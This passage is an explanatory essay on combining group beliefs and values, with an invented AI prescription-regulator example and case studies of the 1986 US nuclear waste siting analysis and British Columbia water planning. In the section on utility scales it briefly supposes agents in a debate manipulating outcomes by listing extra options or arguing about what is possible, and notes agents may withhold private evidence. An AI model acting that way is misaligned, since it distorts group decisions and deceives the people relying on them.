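In Savage's framework, the condition holds if and only if the group's utilities are a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of their probabilities, so it lets a group average beliefs and values separately. The result for values follows from Harsanyi's theorem. The result for beliefs is more surprising. Its proof starts with an event to which everyone gives a probability of one half. Nobody minds whether they win a prize when that event happens or when it doesn't, so the restricted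 condition requires the group to be indifferent too. The group must therefore also give the event a probability of one half. Savage's framework lets people divide events as finely as they like, which provides enough cases of agreement to extend the argument to every event.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, except that the weights on beliefs must add up to one. Unless the group adopts further conditions, one person can have all the weight, or someone can have a negative weight. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) studies groups that satisfy conditions of this kind only approximately, and finds that the groups' utilities and probabilities are approximately linear combinations of their members'.

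Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler made a less restrictive proposal in 2014. Under their no-betting Pareto condition, a unanimous preference counts if there is a single probability at which everyone would have it. Nora favors approval only below 0.375 and Paul only above 0.625, so no single probability could justify their agreement, which looks like a bet between them.

The no-betting condition can still conflict with averaging. Suppose Nora raises her probability of a high rate to 0.3, while Paul assigns a high rate a probability of 0.9 and now values approval at 60 if the rate is high and 45 if it is low. Both favor approval, and both would still narrowly favor it at a shared probability of 0.35. But their average probability is 0.6, and with their average utilities, approval has an expected utility of only 43. The no-betting condition therefore supports approval, while averaging beliefs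 and values separately leads the group to keep the present rules.

Spurious agreement can arise even between people with the same beliefs if those beliefs are imprecise. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives an example in which two politicians consider a reform that will raise one's utility by 30 and lower the other's by 70. Both think the chance that it favors the first is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Neither will say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because each would expect to gain at some probability in that range. A group that had to respect this shared doubt couldn't prefer the status quo either, even though the reform's average utility is −20 whichever politician it favors. Kurata and Nakamura prove that respecting all such doubts usually means ignoring some people's values entirely. They suggest respecting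 shared doubts only when people agree about how good the outcomes are.

### The case for keeping the full principle

Consent is one reason to respect unanimous preferences regardless of people's beliefs. If an option affects only the people who want it, overruling them gives them all something they like less. People who trade shares often disagree about what the shares will be worth, and economists commonly defend such trades by pointing out that both sides want them. Under the no-betting condition, that defence does not apply to trades that are purely bets.

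This argument is weaker for the regulator, because most of the people the error rate could harm are patients who have not agreed to anything. Nora and Paul may still have the authority to decide. Mongin distinguishes whether a unanimous decision is legitimate from whether unanimous preferences give an observer a reason to think the option is better. A committee's vote can bind a public body even if the committee members voted for incompatible reasons.

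Another worry is who decides that an agreement is spurious. People rarely have exactly the same beliefs, so an official who may discount any agreement based on different beliefs can discount almost all of them. The no-betting condition limits this power by requiring the official to show that no single probability could support the choice. But someone must still find out people's probabilities and utilities, and people may misstate them or refuse to reveal them.

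Critics also object that there is no natural place to stop separating beliefs from values. Paul's utility of 80 for a public failure depends on his belief that a scandal would keep AI out of medicine. If the effects of scandals fade within a year, he may have no reason to want one. Outcomes in a decision model usually have further uncertain consequences, so it seems arbitrary to reject unanimous preferences about options while accepting them about outcomes.

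Mongin finds this objection powerful, but he takes it as a reason to distrust unanimity about outcomes too. In a variant of his example, everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make the poor better off. Some people want only the first effect and others want only the second, but each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the other, so everyone supports the bridge. Mongin says the observer still has to decide whether the two effects are good, and the agreement doesn't settle this. His argument is persuasive for an outside observer, but it would be strange to tell the people who have to live with the bridge that their agreement doesn't settle whether its effects are good.

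### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

A group that combines beliefs separately still has to choose a formula. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities, and the performance weights for Farah and Martin were one version of it. Geometric pooling works with odds, *o* = p / (1 − p), while multiplicative pooling multiplies the odds together without the fractional exponents:

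linear: p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

geometric: o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

multiplicative: o = o₁ × o₂

Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each formula gives the correct probability. The table applies their results to Nora's probability of 0.1 and Paul's of 0.8, weighted equally. It gives both people Nora's utilities so that only their beliefs differ.

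| Formula | Combined probability | Value of approval | A situation in which it is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.45 | 44 | One of two accounts of the system is true, each equally likely, and each person reports the probability under one of them |
| Geometric | 0.40 | 48 | Each has separate evidence but reports log-odds twice as large as the evidence supports |
| Multiplicative | 0.31 | 55.4 | Each has separate evidence and reports it accurately |

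The last two rows assume both people started from a probability of 0.5. If they had both started from 0.3, multiplying their odds would count that starting point twice. Correcting for this raises the multiplicative figure to 0.51, and approval falls to 39. So the regulator can't choose a formula without knowing where the experts' numbers came from.

A drawback of linear pooling is that the result can depend on whether people update on new evidence before or after averaging their probabilities. Suppose an audit produces a result that has a 30 per cent chance of occurring if the error rate is high and a 50 per cent chance if it is low. If Nora and Paul update their probabilities and then average them, they get 0.38, just above the regulator's threshold of 0.375. If they average first and then update, they get 0.33 and approve the system. Geometric pooling gives 0.29 in this case, and the order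 makes no difference, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity.

In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, Dietrich (2021) examines when a group can both maximize expected utility and update by Bayes' rule, as a rational individual would. He shows that, given continuity and a minimal Pareto condition, the only rules that allow this combine people's values linearly and their beliefs geometrically. But by the theorem of Gilboa and colleagues, a group that pools beliefs geometrically violates even the restricted Pareto condition.

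A linear pool can avoid the inconsistency if the group responds to evidence by giving more weight to whoever predicted it better. Nora had given the audit result a 48 per cent chance and Paul 34 per cent. If the group scales their weights in the ratio 48 to 34, the weighted average of their updated probabilities is also 0.33.

*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) notes that geometric pooling, unlike linear pooling, lacks coherent marginalization, so dividing a category can change its total probability. Suppose an analyst splits the category of high error rates into "high" and "very high". Nora divides her 0.1 equally between them, while Paul gives 0.79 to "high" and 0.01 to "very high". The geometric pool's total for the two drops from 0.40 to 0.34, which is enough to make the regulator approve, even though Nora's and Paul's own totals haven't changed.

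Geometric pools are also open to manipulation. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) proves that no externally Bayesian pool can be continuous, treat everyone alike, respect unanimity and also prevent strategic misreporting, as the paper defines it. A regulator whose experts have a stake in the decision therefore can't rely on the pooling formula to make them report honestly.

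All these formulas can fail when people hold private information. Mongin gives the example of two people who each draw a ball from an urn in which, say, one ball in ten is white. Neither sees the other's draw. Each is asked for the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will answer 0.1, because the total is even only if the other ball is also white. If both answer 0.1, any average of their answers is also 0.1. But an observer who knows the setup can work out that both balls are white, so the total is certainly even. Mongin shows that the full Pareto principle would still require the observer to accept the unanimous 0.1, and so would a version restricted to people who agree on their reasons.

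The problem disappears if the two people tell each other their answers, because each can then infer what the other drew and correct their own answer. A debate could help by revealing private evidence before anyone states a final probability. It doesn't help if an agent gains by keeping its evidence private.

### Facts from one panel, values from another

The usual design takes probabilities from experts and utilities from stakeholders. It keeps Hylland and Zeckhauser's assumption that the group combines beliefs and values separately, but drops their guarantee that the group will never choose something everyone opposes. It also leaves out the stakeholders' beliefs and the experts' values, whereas Hylland and Zeckhauser assume that each person contributes both.

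If the expert panel puts the probability of a high rate at 0.3 and Nora and Paul supply the values, approval is worth 40 and the regulator keeps the present rules. This decision is hard to object to on Nora and Paul's behalf, because their agreement depended on incompatible forecasts. If they both accepted 0.3, Nora would value approval at 56 and Paul at 24, and they would see that they want different things.

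The design can also overrule agreement that isn't spurious. Suppose every stakeholder has Nora's utilities and puts the probability of a high rate at 0.5. Approval is worth 40 to each of them, and they all want the present rules for the same reasons. With the panel's probability of 0.3, approval is worth 56, so the regulator approves a system that every stakeholder opposes. The only justification for overruling them is that the experts are more likely to be right. Mongin's objection doesn't justify it, since the stakeholders agree on both the facts and the values.

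That may be a good justification if the experts have a strong record and nothing to gain, but it doesn't follow from any of these theorems. Mongin observes that economists who reject the Pareto principle for uncertain options say little about how the observer should form a probability, apart from using all the relevant information. Relying on an expert panel to provide the probability requires a judgment about whom to trust. If the panel is wrong, the stakeholders bear the consequences of a forecast they did not believe.

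The regulator could reduce this drawback by showing the stakeholders the panel's evidence before they state their values. If they all come to accept the panel's probability, the group can respect every unanimous preference without contradiction. Even the restricted conditions require the group to respect a consensus among stakeholders who weigh outcomes differently but accept the same forecasts, as in water use planning in British Columbia. If the stakeholders remain unconvinced, the regulator still has to choose between their agreement and the panel's forecast.

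The values panel should also judge ends and leave means to the experts. Otherwise Paul's prediction that a scandal would keep AI out of medicine would enter the decision as a value, and nobody would check it.

### Putting two people's utilities on one scale

Averaging utilities requires a common scale, and people's choices don't provide one. Suppose Nora and Paul both accept a probability of 0.3. Approval is 6 points better than the present rules for Nora and 26 points worse for Paul, so the group keeps the present rules. If we multiply all of Nora's utilities by five, she would still make the same choices, because Savage's theorem leaves the unit of her scale open. But her gain is now 30 points, which outweighs Paul's loss, so the group approves.

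The usual solution is to set everyone's worst outcome to 0 and everyone's best outcome to the same maximum, then add up the utilities. Economists call this relative utilitarianism, and *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) combines it with averaged beliefs. But someone has to decide which outcomes to use as the ends of the scale.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, take an example from David Pearce about five kindergarten children. Under one option, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If each child's scale covers only these two options, the option that child prefers scores 1 and the other scores 0. The extra toys then win four to one, and this method always amounts to a majority vote when there are only two options. If the scales also cover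 outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one extra toy adds almost nothing to their scores and the cure wins easily.

Peitler and Schlag prove that the two scales follow from different principles. Both sets of principles require the group to maximize expected utility, respect unanimity and treat everyone alike. If the group must also ignore preferences about unavailable options, the scale must be based on the available options. If removing an option must never change how the group ranks the others, the scale must be based on all possible options. The group can't fully meet both of these last two requirements along with the others, so it has to decide which of the two matters more. It can still meet a weakened version of the other.

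Agents in a debate can exploit either choice. If the scale covers only available options, an agent can change people's influence by getting another option listed, even one nobody would choose. If it covers all possible options, the agents can argue about what is possible. Adding a catastrophe that only some patients fear stretches those patients' scales, so their other concerns get less weight.

Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, offers a different basis for comparing people. He separates what people want for themselves from what they want for others. His sovereignty condition requires the group to follow a person's own preference whenever a choice affects only that person. If expected utility also holds, and people's concerns for themselves and for others are separable, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of what people want for themselves. In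 another theorem, Mori allows people to have different beliefs. Under a modified sovereignty condition, the group's belief is then a combination of theirs with weights that add up to one.

On this view, Paul's wish for a public failure would not count towards the utility of approval, because it concerns what happens to other people. If approval would affect him as a patient just as it would affect Nora, he would have the same utilities as her. At their average probability of 0.45, approval would be worth 44, so the group would still keep the present rules, but now because of the risk to patients rather than anyone's wish for a scandal. A drawback of Mori's condition is that the group may reject an option that everyone prefers because they care about others.

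Mori then uses people's concern for one another to set the weights. Suppose three people compare improvements for a rural patient and a city patient. One thinks the two improvements matter equally, another thinks the rural patient's matters twice as much, and the third thinks it matters four times as much. The group uses the geometric mean of these ratios, which is two. The method assumes that everyone gives everyone else some positive weight and respects their preferences about their own lives, so it would not work if someone wanted other patients to come to harm.

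Letting people decide how much weight others get also builds their prejudices into the decision. Mori acknowledges that people might give less weight to others because of their race, gender or class, and that someone with a large family could count for more than someone without one. Scaling everyone's utilities to the same range from worst to best avoids relying on other people's opinions, but it assumes that the most each person could gain matters equally. A patient who might lose a life-saving medicine would then get the same weight as a patient who might save a trip to the clinic.

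## The US nuclear waste repository analysis of 1986

The prescription regulator is an invented example, but the US government used the same method in 1986 for a decision about where to bury its most radioactive waste. In May the Department of Energy (1986) published a comparison of five sites in which technical specialists supplied the facts and managers supplied the values. The department then chose three sites for detailed study, including the one ranked last in the comparison.

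The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Secretary of Energy to nominate at least five sites and recommend three of them to the president for "characterization", which meant digging shafts to the depth of a repository and testing the rock. Three of the five candidates were in salt: Deaf Smith County in Texas, Davis Canyon in Utah and Richton Dome in Mississippi. The other two were Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which consists of tuff, a rock formed from volcanic ash, and Hanford in Washington State, which is on basalt. The Department of Energy expected to spend more than $500 million on each site it characterized, while Merkhofer and Keeney (1987), in *A Multiattribute Utility Analysis of Alternative Sites*, put the cost at up to $1 billion.

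The Department of Energy had already ranked the sites in December 1984, using three simple methods to combine their ratings on its siting guidelines. It received more than 20,000 comments on the drafts, many of them about the ranking methods. The department's *A Methodology for Aiding Repository Siting Decisions* (1985) acknowledged the main criticisms, which were that two of the methods lacked a firm theoretical basis and that the department had not followed the recommended procedure for the third, which weighted and added the ratings. The department decided to start again with a formal multi-attribute utility analysis.

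### Specialists and managers

The 1985 paper made technical experts responsible for knowledge and policymakers for preferences. In the analysis, six panels of specialists estimated how each site would perform, and four senior managers in the department's waste office set the value trade-offs. Neither group saw the other's judgments until the analysts had combined them. This made it harder to cheat, because a specialist who wanted a particular site to win could not know how far an estimate had to move to change the result.

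The department also excluded its regional offices and their main contractors, which ran the work at the sites, from the scoring. But headquarters staff led every panel, so the facts and the values still came from the same organization. The 1982 act gave states and Native American tribes a prominent role in choosing a site, yet they set none of the trade-offs.

The analysts divided the objectives between two periods. Fourteen objectives covered the roughly 80 years before closure, when workers would build, fill and seal the repository. Eight concerned deaths, counted separately for workers and the public, for radiation and other causes, and for the repository and transport. Three concerned damage to scenery, historic places and wildlife, one concerned disruption to local communities, and two concerned costs. The analysts left out "minimize air pollution" because it was only a means of protecting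 health, scenery and wildlife.

The two objectives for the period after closure were to minimize harm to health in the first 10,000 years and in the 90,000 years after that. Since nobody can predict where people will live or what they will eat so far ahead, the specialists instead estimated how much radioactive material would escape, as a multiple of the limits set by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA had assumed that releases at its limits would cause 10 cancer deaths over 10,000 years for every 1,000 metric tons of waste, or about 700 deaths for a full repository.

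### Nearly perfect scores after closure

A panel listed events that could affect a sealed repository, such as fault movement, a volcanic eruption, accidental drilling or leaking shafts. It normally dropped an event with a probability below 1 in 10,000 over 10,000 years, unless the event might increase releases enormously. Before estimating probabilities, panel members practiced on calibration questions with known answers and saw how well they had done. The department used these questions to train the experts, not to weight their estimates. Members then made individual estimates, discussed them and agreed on a shared set.

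The analysis gave expected conditions a probability of 96 to 98 per cent at every site. The next most likely scenario was an unexpected feature in the rock, such as an undetected fault, at 1.3 to 2.4 per cent. Each site's expected utility therefore depended mostly on how it would perform under expected conditions.

The specialists estimated releases by scoring each site from 0 to 10, with every two points representing a tenfold reduction. A score of 2 meant releases at the EPA's limits, and 10 meant releases 10,000 times lower. They voted by secret ballot, discussed the results and repeated the exercise two weeks later, with little change. Under expected conditions in the first 10,000 years, Hanford scored 8 and the other four sites scored 10. The low estimates, which members thought had only a 1 in 20 chance of being too favorable, were 8 for the salt sites, 5 for Yucca Mountain and 4 for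 Hanford.

The managers then decided how much these differences mattered. For the first 10,000 years, they used the formula:

utility = 100 × (1 − y)

Here *y* is the release as a multiple of the EPA's limits, so a site with no releases gets 100 and a site exactly at the limits gets 0. A score of 10 converts to 99.99 and a score of 8 to 99.90. Hanford's releases were ten times as high as the other sites', but it lost only 0.09 points for this. The managers reasoned that releases 10,000 times below the limits have little practical advantage over releases 100 times below them.

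To weight the two periods, the managers considered a pair of imaginary sites. One released almost nothing in the first 10,000 years but 100 times the limits over the next 90,000. The other released ten times the limits in the first period and almost nothing afterwards. One could prefer the first site because regulations emphasize the first 10,000 years, or the second because it releases a tenth as much overall. One could also call them equal because they release material at roughly the same yearly rate, and the managers adopted this view for their main calculation. If *k₁* and *k₂* are the weights on the two periods, equal utilities imply:

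99.99k₁ − 1011.11k₂ = −900k₁ + 99.99k₂

Since the weights add up to 1, *k₁* is 0.526 and *k₂* is 0.474. The table shows the resulting expected utilities and the constant rate of release that would be equally bad. The last column uses the EPA's assumption about cancer, which the department thought probably overstated the number of deaths.

| Site | Expected utility after closure | Releases per 10,000 years, as a share of the EPA's limits | Deaths per 10,000 years |
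|---|---|---|---|
| Davis Canyon | 99.99 | 0.00011 | 0.1 |
| Richton Dome | 99.99 | 0.00011 | 0.1 |
| Deaf Smith | 99.98 | 0.00023 | 0.2 |
| Yucca Mountain | 99.98 | 0.00023 | 0.2 |
| Hanford | 99.76 | 0.0024 | 1.7 |

Changing the probabilities, the scores or the weights on the two periods one at a time made little difference to this order. But the department acknowledged that errors of judgment, or unforeseen ways for waste to escape, might matter more than the small differences between the sites.

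### How cost came to drive the ranking

For the period before closure, the managers expressed every impact in dollars. They treated a worker's death as equivalent to $1 million in extra cost, and the death of a member of the public as $4 million. The worst level of damage to scenery counted as $100 million, and the worst level of disruption to local communities as $500 million. Each $200 million lowered a site's utility by one point.

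| Site | Expected deaths | Repository cost ($ billion) | Transport cost ($ billion) | All impacts ($ billion) | Utility before closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | 40 | 7.5 | 1.4 | 9.1 | 75.7 |
| Richton Dome | 39 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 10.2 | 70.1 |
| Deaf Smith | 43 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 10.8 | 66.9 |
| Davis Canyon | 44 | 10.4 | 1.2 | 11.9 | 61.3 |
| Hanford | 72 | 12.9 | 1.5 | 14.5 | 48.5 |

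Most of the expected deaths would come from ordinary mining and traffic accidents, not from radiation. In dollar terms, deaths, environmental damage and disruption together ranged from $142 million at Hanford to $300 million at Davis Canyon, a difference of $158 million, while the sites' financial costs differed by more than $5 billion. The department explained that earlier rounds of screening had removed sites likely to do badly on safety or the environment, but not sites likely to be expensive.

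The ranking stayed the same when the analysts multiplied the value of preventing a death by 25, so it didn't depend on a low value for human life. By the department's figures, Richton Dome would rank above Yucca Mountain only if preventing a death were worth about $60 million for a worker and $250 million for a member of the public.

In *Analysis of the MUA Decision Methodology for HLW Repository Siting*, Weiner and Quiggle later criticized the analysis because construction costs drove the results for the period before closure. They kept the department's site estimates but took new values from 15 students at an environmental college in Washington State. Some students could not imagine a cost that would be too high. With the students' values, Richton Dome came first with a utility of 71.3, followed by Deaf Smith (70.3), Yucca Mountain (68.0), Hanford (57.7) and Davis Canyon (55.8).

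This shows that the order of the sites depended on whose values the analysts used. But only about three students supplied the values for each attribute, and Weiner and Quiggle averaged their answers, so the ranking may not match any one student's values. The students' values also put the same three sites on top as the managers' values had, so the department would have chosen Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome and Deaf Smith with either set if it had picked the three highest-ranked sites.

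### The weight on long-term safety

The analysts combined the two periods with a second weighted sum:

composite utility = (1 − k) × utility before closure + k × expected utility after closure

The weight on long-term safety is *k*, and the department calculated the ranking across its full range, from 0 to 1. Yucca Mountain leads Richton Dome by 5.6 points before closure and trails it by 0.01 points afterwards, so the two tie when 5.6 × (1 − k) = 0.01 × k, at a *k* of about 0.998. Below that, the order is Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome, Deaf Smith, Davis Canyon and Hanford, and Hanford is last at every value of *k*.

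A weight of 0.998 is hard to interpret by itself, so the department converted weights into lives. At a *k* of 0.5, preventing one cancer death after closure is worth accepting 3.8 cancer deaths before it. At 0.99, it is worth accepting 372, and the same formula gives nearly 1,900 at 0.998. Almost nobody would value future lives that much more than present ones, so the choice of weight hardly matters under the best estimates.

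The value of *k* mattered a great deal when the analysts repeated the calculation with pessimistic estimates, using the low scores and the high probabilities for harmful events after closure. Yucca Mountain's score fell the most because an unexpected feature in the rock could cause relatively large releases there. The site lost first place once *k* passed about 0.2, which roughly means treating a cancer death before closure and one after it as equally bad. It dropped out of the top three above about 0.35, where preventing one later death is worth preventing about two earlier ones.

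The department called its ranking stable except under the most extreme assumptions and weights. The pessimistic estimates were extreme because they assumed that many things would turn out badly at once. But a weight of 0.35 on long-term safety was not extreme, since the department's own guidelines required it to give long-term safety "primary significance". The safety of Yucca Mountain was therefore a factual crux for many reasonable weights, even though the sites looked almost identical under the best estimates.

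The three leading sites also changed when the analysts left out some of the objectives:

| Objectives included | Top three sites |
|---|---|
| All | Yucca Mountain, Richton Dome, Deaf Smith |
| All except cost, with k below 0.57 | Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith, Hanford |
| All except cost, with k above 0.57 | Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith, Richton Dome |
| Health and safety only | Richton Dome, Deaf Smith, Davis Canyon |

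### The case for Hanford

On 28 May 1986, Energy Secretary John Herrington announced that the president had approved Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith and Hanford. The same three sites had led the department's ranking in 1984, before it adopted the new method, as the trade newsletter The Radioactive Exchange noted in *WA, NV, TX Selected for 1st HLW Repository* (1986). The newsletter also reported how the department justified including Hanford.

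Its first argument was that Hanford would still perform more than 100 times better than the EPA required after closure, so ranking last in that period mattered little in practice. This is consistent with the managers' values and the specialists' best estimates. The low estimates support it less well, because a score of 4 meant releases at a tenth of the limits.

Next, the department argued that Hanford did poorly in the period before closure mainly because of cost, which the guidelines treated as one of the least important considerations. Without cost, Hanford came first for that period. However, it had the most expected deaths and led only because it would do little damage to scenery or local communities. If the managers had valued each life about a third more, Yucca Mountain would have overtaken it. If they had tripled the value, to a still modest $3 million for a worker and $12 million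 for a member of the public, Hanford would have dropped to fourth.

The guidelines said that cost was less important than safety, but like any weight without a range, this did not specify how much cost was worth how much safety. The managers had set specific trade-offs, which implied that building at Hanford instead of Richton Dome would be worse by the equivalent of $4.3 billion. When the department set cost aside to defend Hanford, it replaced those trade-offs with a rule that gave no weight to the billions in extra cost. Officials did say they would build at an expensive site only if further study showed it was worth the money.

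The third argument was that sites in the same kind of rock might share a flaw, so if one failed, the others might fail too. The guidelines therefore required the department to consider different rock types and groundwater settings when choosing its final three. Because three of the five candidates were in salt, only a set with both Yucca Mountain and Hanford could include three kinds of rock.

This is a sensible reason to choose a site that would come last on its own, but it depends on a probability that the published analysis did not include. Suppose each site has a 20 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If the two salt sites, Deaf Smith and Richton Dome, are always either both flawed or both sound, the chance that they and Yucca Mountain all fail is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. Replacing Richton Dome with Hanford reduces it to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. If having no usable site would cost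 $10 billion, the reduction is worth $320 million. But if flaws in the two salt sites are unrelated, the chance of total failure is 0.8 per cent with either set, and Richton Dome is the better choice because it would be cheaper to build.

The specialists could have estimated how likely the salt sites were to share a flaw. The department knew that its method evaluated sites individually, not in combination, but it considered a full portfolio analysis too difficult and said that analysts rarely did one. It judged the combinations in a separate document.

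Keeney published his own portfolio analysis in 1987. He concluded that studying the sites one after another would save well over $1 billion compared with studying three at once, mainly because the later studies might not be needed. He also found that if the department had to study three sites at once, it could have chosen a better set.

The department had asked a board of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review its method. After seeing how the department applied it to one site, the board predicted in April 1986 that cost would have "a major, if not controlling, effect" on the rankings before closure. The board took this as confirmation that the method was mainly useful for clarifying what a decision involved, not for making it. The department quoted this advice when it warned that its rankings needed careful consideration. The advice was good, but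 it also let officials cite the method as evidence of rigor and still depart from the ranking.

### Lawsuits and the 1987 law

Nevada filed five lawsuits on the day of the announcement, Texas sued the next day, and Washington State was preparing to sue. Nevada's suits challenged, among other things, the environmental assessment of Yucca Mountain and the department's refusal to let states pay for court challenges with money from the nuclear waste fund.

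Herrington also announced that day that the department would indefinitely postpone its search for a second repository. He said that reactors would produce less waste than expected and denied that politics had influenced the decision. The Radioactive Exchange interviewed officials in the three states and congressional staff on both sides of the issue, and found nobody who supported the postponement. Almost everyone interviewed thought it violated the 1982 act. The department had published its calculations for the first repository, but it released no analysis to support the postponement.

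In December 1987, Congress amended the act and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain. This ended the comparison before the department had completed detailed studies of the three sites. Yucca Mountain had ranked first in the 1986 analysis, but according to Weiner and Quiggle, Congress followed no methodical analysis and apparently considered only what was politically feasible.

Congress approved Yucca Mountain in 2002 over Nevada's formal objection, and the Department of Energy applied for a construction license in 2008. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress then stopped funding the project. As of 2026, Yucca Mountain holds no nuclear waste, and the United States has no permanent repository for spent fuel from its power plants.

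### What went wrong

Errors in the estimates don't explain the choice of Hanford. It ranked last both before and after closure, whether all the sites were judged on best, optimistic or pessimistic assumptions. The cost estimates were uncertain by 35 per cent in either direction, but the sites' costs would probably rise or fall together. Even if Hanford's repository cost had fallen to its low estimate while the others stayed the same, Hanford would only just have beaten Richton Dome. Errors mattered more for Yucca Mountain, where pessimistic assumptions could change the result.

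The managers' values don't explain it either, since the students' very different values also put Hanford outside the top three. Still, the department could not easily defend the values it used. Its managers could state what the department wanted but had no special authority to decide how much disruption a community in Texas should accept to save the program money. Weiner and Quiggle recommended taking values from the public or from stakeholders, and letting experts from states, tribes and other agencies help score the sites.

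Including states and tribes would have made the process fairer and might have exposed weak estimates earlier, but it probably would not have produced agreement. Nevada objected to the site that performed best overall, and states that didn't want the waste on any terms had no reason to accept a ranking based on trade-offs. The analysis compared the burden at five sites but didn't address why any state should accept it.

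The most damaging mistake was a mismatch between the analysis and the department's decision. Merkhofer and Keeney describe the analysis as an aid to choosing three sites, but it measured how good each site would be for a repository. The department then chose the set partly on a factual claim about shared flaws, to which it had not assigned a probability, and set aside the managers' trade-offs between cost and other harms. Keeping the specialists and managers apart protected the ranking from manipulation but not the final choice, because the department made that choice outside the analysis. Congress later also decided outside the analysis, on a larger scale.

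From 2003 to 2006, the UK's Committee on Radioactive Waste Management divided the task in a similar way. Specialists scored the options, and the committee's members set the weights after consulting the public and interested groups. The members did not manage the program that would carry out the decision, and they treated the scores as one input to their discussions. They also compared methods, such as long-term storage and deep burial, rather than sites, so the analysis matched the question they had to answer and no community stood to lose from the result.

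In 2006 the committee recommended deep burial, with secure storage until a repository was ready, and said communities should be willing partners in choosing a site. This postponed the hardest conflict of values, and the UK has not yet chosen a site.

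## Water use planning in British Columbia

When British Columbia reviewed its hydroelectric dams, committees of local residents, environmental groups, government agencies and the power company supplied the values, while specialists estimated what each way of running a dam would do. In the US nuclear waste analysis, the program's managers had supplied the values. The British Columbia reviews led to 23 water use plans, and 22 of the committees reached consensus. On the Bridge River, the committee chose an experiment that ran long enough to test the specialists' forecast.

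### Why the province reviewed its dams

BC Hydro, a provincially owned company, supplies electricity to 95 per cent of British Columbians. Companies had built dams in the province for more than a century before the law required environmental assessments, so most water licences had few or no conditions to protect rivers. BC Hydro ran its dams mainly for electricity and, in some places, flood control.

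*Water for Power, Water for Nature* (Mattison, Nowlan and colleagues, 2014) describes how pressure for change built up in the 1990s. BC Hydro reviewed its own operations and concluded in 1995 that it was balancing power with other uses of water, but the province found its work on fisheries inadequate. In 1996 the company drained most of a reservoir on the Bridge River system. An auditor appointed by the province concluded that this had killed many fish, though a later review by consultants and BC Hydro disagreed. In 1997, Indigenous, fishing and conservation groups complained to an international commission that Canada was failing to enforce its fisheries law against BC Hydro.

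BC Hydro had its own reason to cooperate. Federal law prohibited damage to fish habitat, and the company's dams could not operate without causing some. If Canada's fisheries department approved a water use plan, the company would comply with the law by following it. A trial committee on the Alouette River had also shown that opposing groups could agree on how to run a dam.

The province announced the program in November 1996. It agreed to refund part of BC Hydro's water licence fees to cover lost electricity and other costs, up to a total of $50 million a year. It also limited how far the plans could change operations on the Peace and Columbia rivers, where four power stations produce more than half of the electricity BC Hydro needs. So before most of the committees met, the government had already decided roughly how much power it would give up. Mattison and colleagues credit the spending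 limit with keeping the options realistic, but it also meant that the committees didn't have to decide the largest trade-off.

### From objectives to a consequence table

The province's 1998 guidelines divided the work into 13 steps. A committee first turned its members' concerns into objectives, such as healthier fish populations, less flooding, better recreation and cheap power. Specialists helped it choose a performance measure for each objective, such as the amount of river suitable for spawning. Members then proposed ways of operating the dam, and engineers used a computer model to estimate how each would score on those measures.

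The results went into a consequence table, with a row for each measure and a column for each option. In tables from a related process, BC Hydro also showed whether more or less of each measure was better, and the smallest difference between two options that counted as significant. The prescription regulator could set out its own choice in the same way, with an invented figure for the smallest difference:

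| Measure | Better if | Smallest difference that counts | Present rules | Approve (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients injured per year | Lower | 10 | 20 | 78 |
| Average wait for a renewal, in days | Lower | 1 | 9 | 3.4 |

Each person can now ask whether cutting the average wait by 5.6 days is worth 58 more injuries a year. Someone who weights safety and access equally would say yes, because those weights imply accepting up to 70 injuries for that improvement. But people can also answer without stating any weights, and two people can choose the same option for different reasons.

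The committees could only advise. The comptroller of water rights, a provincial official, made the final decision on each plan, and the federal fisheries department then reviewed it.

### The committees that struggled to agree

Some of the 22 agreements were hard to reach. The Coquitlam River, near Vancouver, had too little water in summer for fish, households and cheap power. After two years of meetings, committee members spent 12 hours trying to choose a flow, but more than one person blocked each option. They ended the deadlock by agreeing to commission a two-year study and test higher flows, which they could do without agreeing on a permanent flow. In 2003 the committee unanimously dropped one of the two planned test flows, though with some reservations.

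Unlike the other planning processes, the one for the Cheakamus River, north of Vancouver, did not end in consensus. In 1997 the fisheries department ordered BC Hydro to release more water there. BC Hydro appealed, and the two settled on an interim flow. A 20-member committee then met 25 times between 1999 and 2002, agreed on performance measures and compared 25 options.

Late in the process, eight of the 16 remaining members objected that the measures undervalued artificial side channels as fish habitat. They wanted to keep the higher interim flows and monitor them for another three to five years. The other eight, including the representatives of BC Hydro and the fisheries department, accepted the measures and the model, which favored lower flows. The committee had to agree on what counted as habitat before it could weigh fish against power, but its earlier agreement on this had broken down.

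Another explanation from Mattison and colleagues is that commercial rafters joined late, after missing much of the analysis, and refused to endorse the plan because they were focused on the flows their businesses needed. Both explanations may be true, but they suggest different remedies. A better habitat measure would have addressed the eight objectors' concerns, whereas the rafters needed to be involved earlier.

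BC Hydro submitted a plan based on what Mattison and colleagues call the majority view, although they report an even split. After public hearings, the comptroller recommended more water for rafting in July and August. He also recommended a review after five years instead of 20, because the Squamish Nation, whose territory includes the river, had raised concerns. His 2006 order still required less water than the interim settlement had, so BC Hydro gained extra power worth about $7 million a year.

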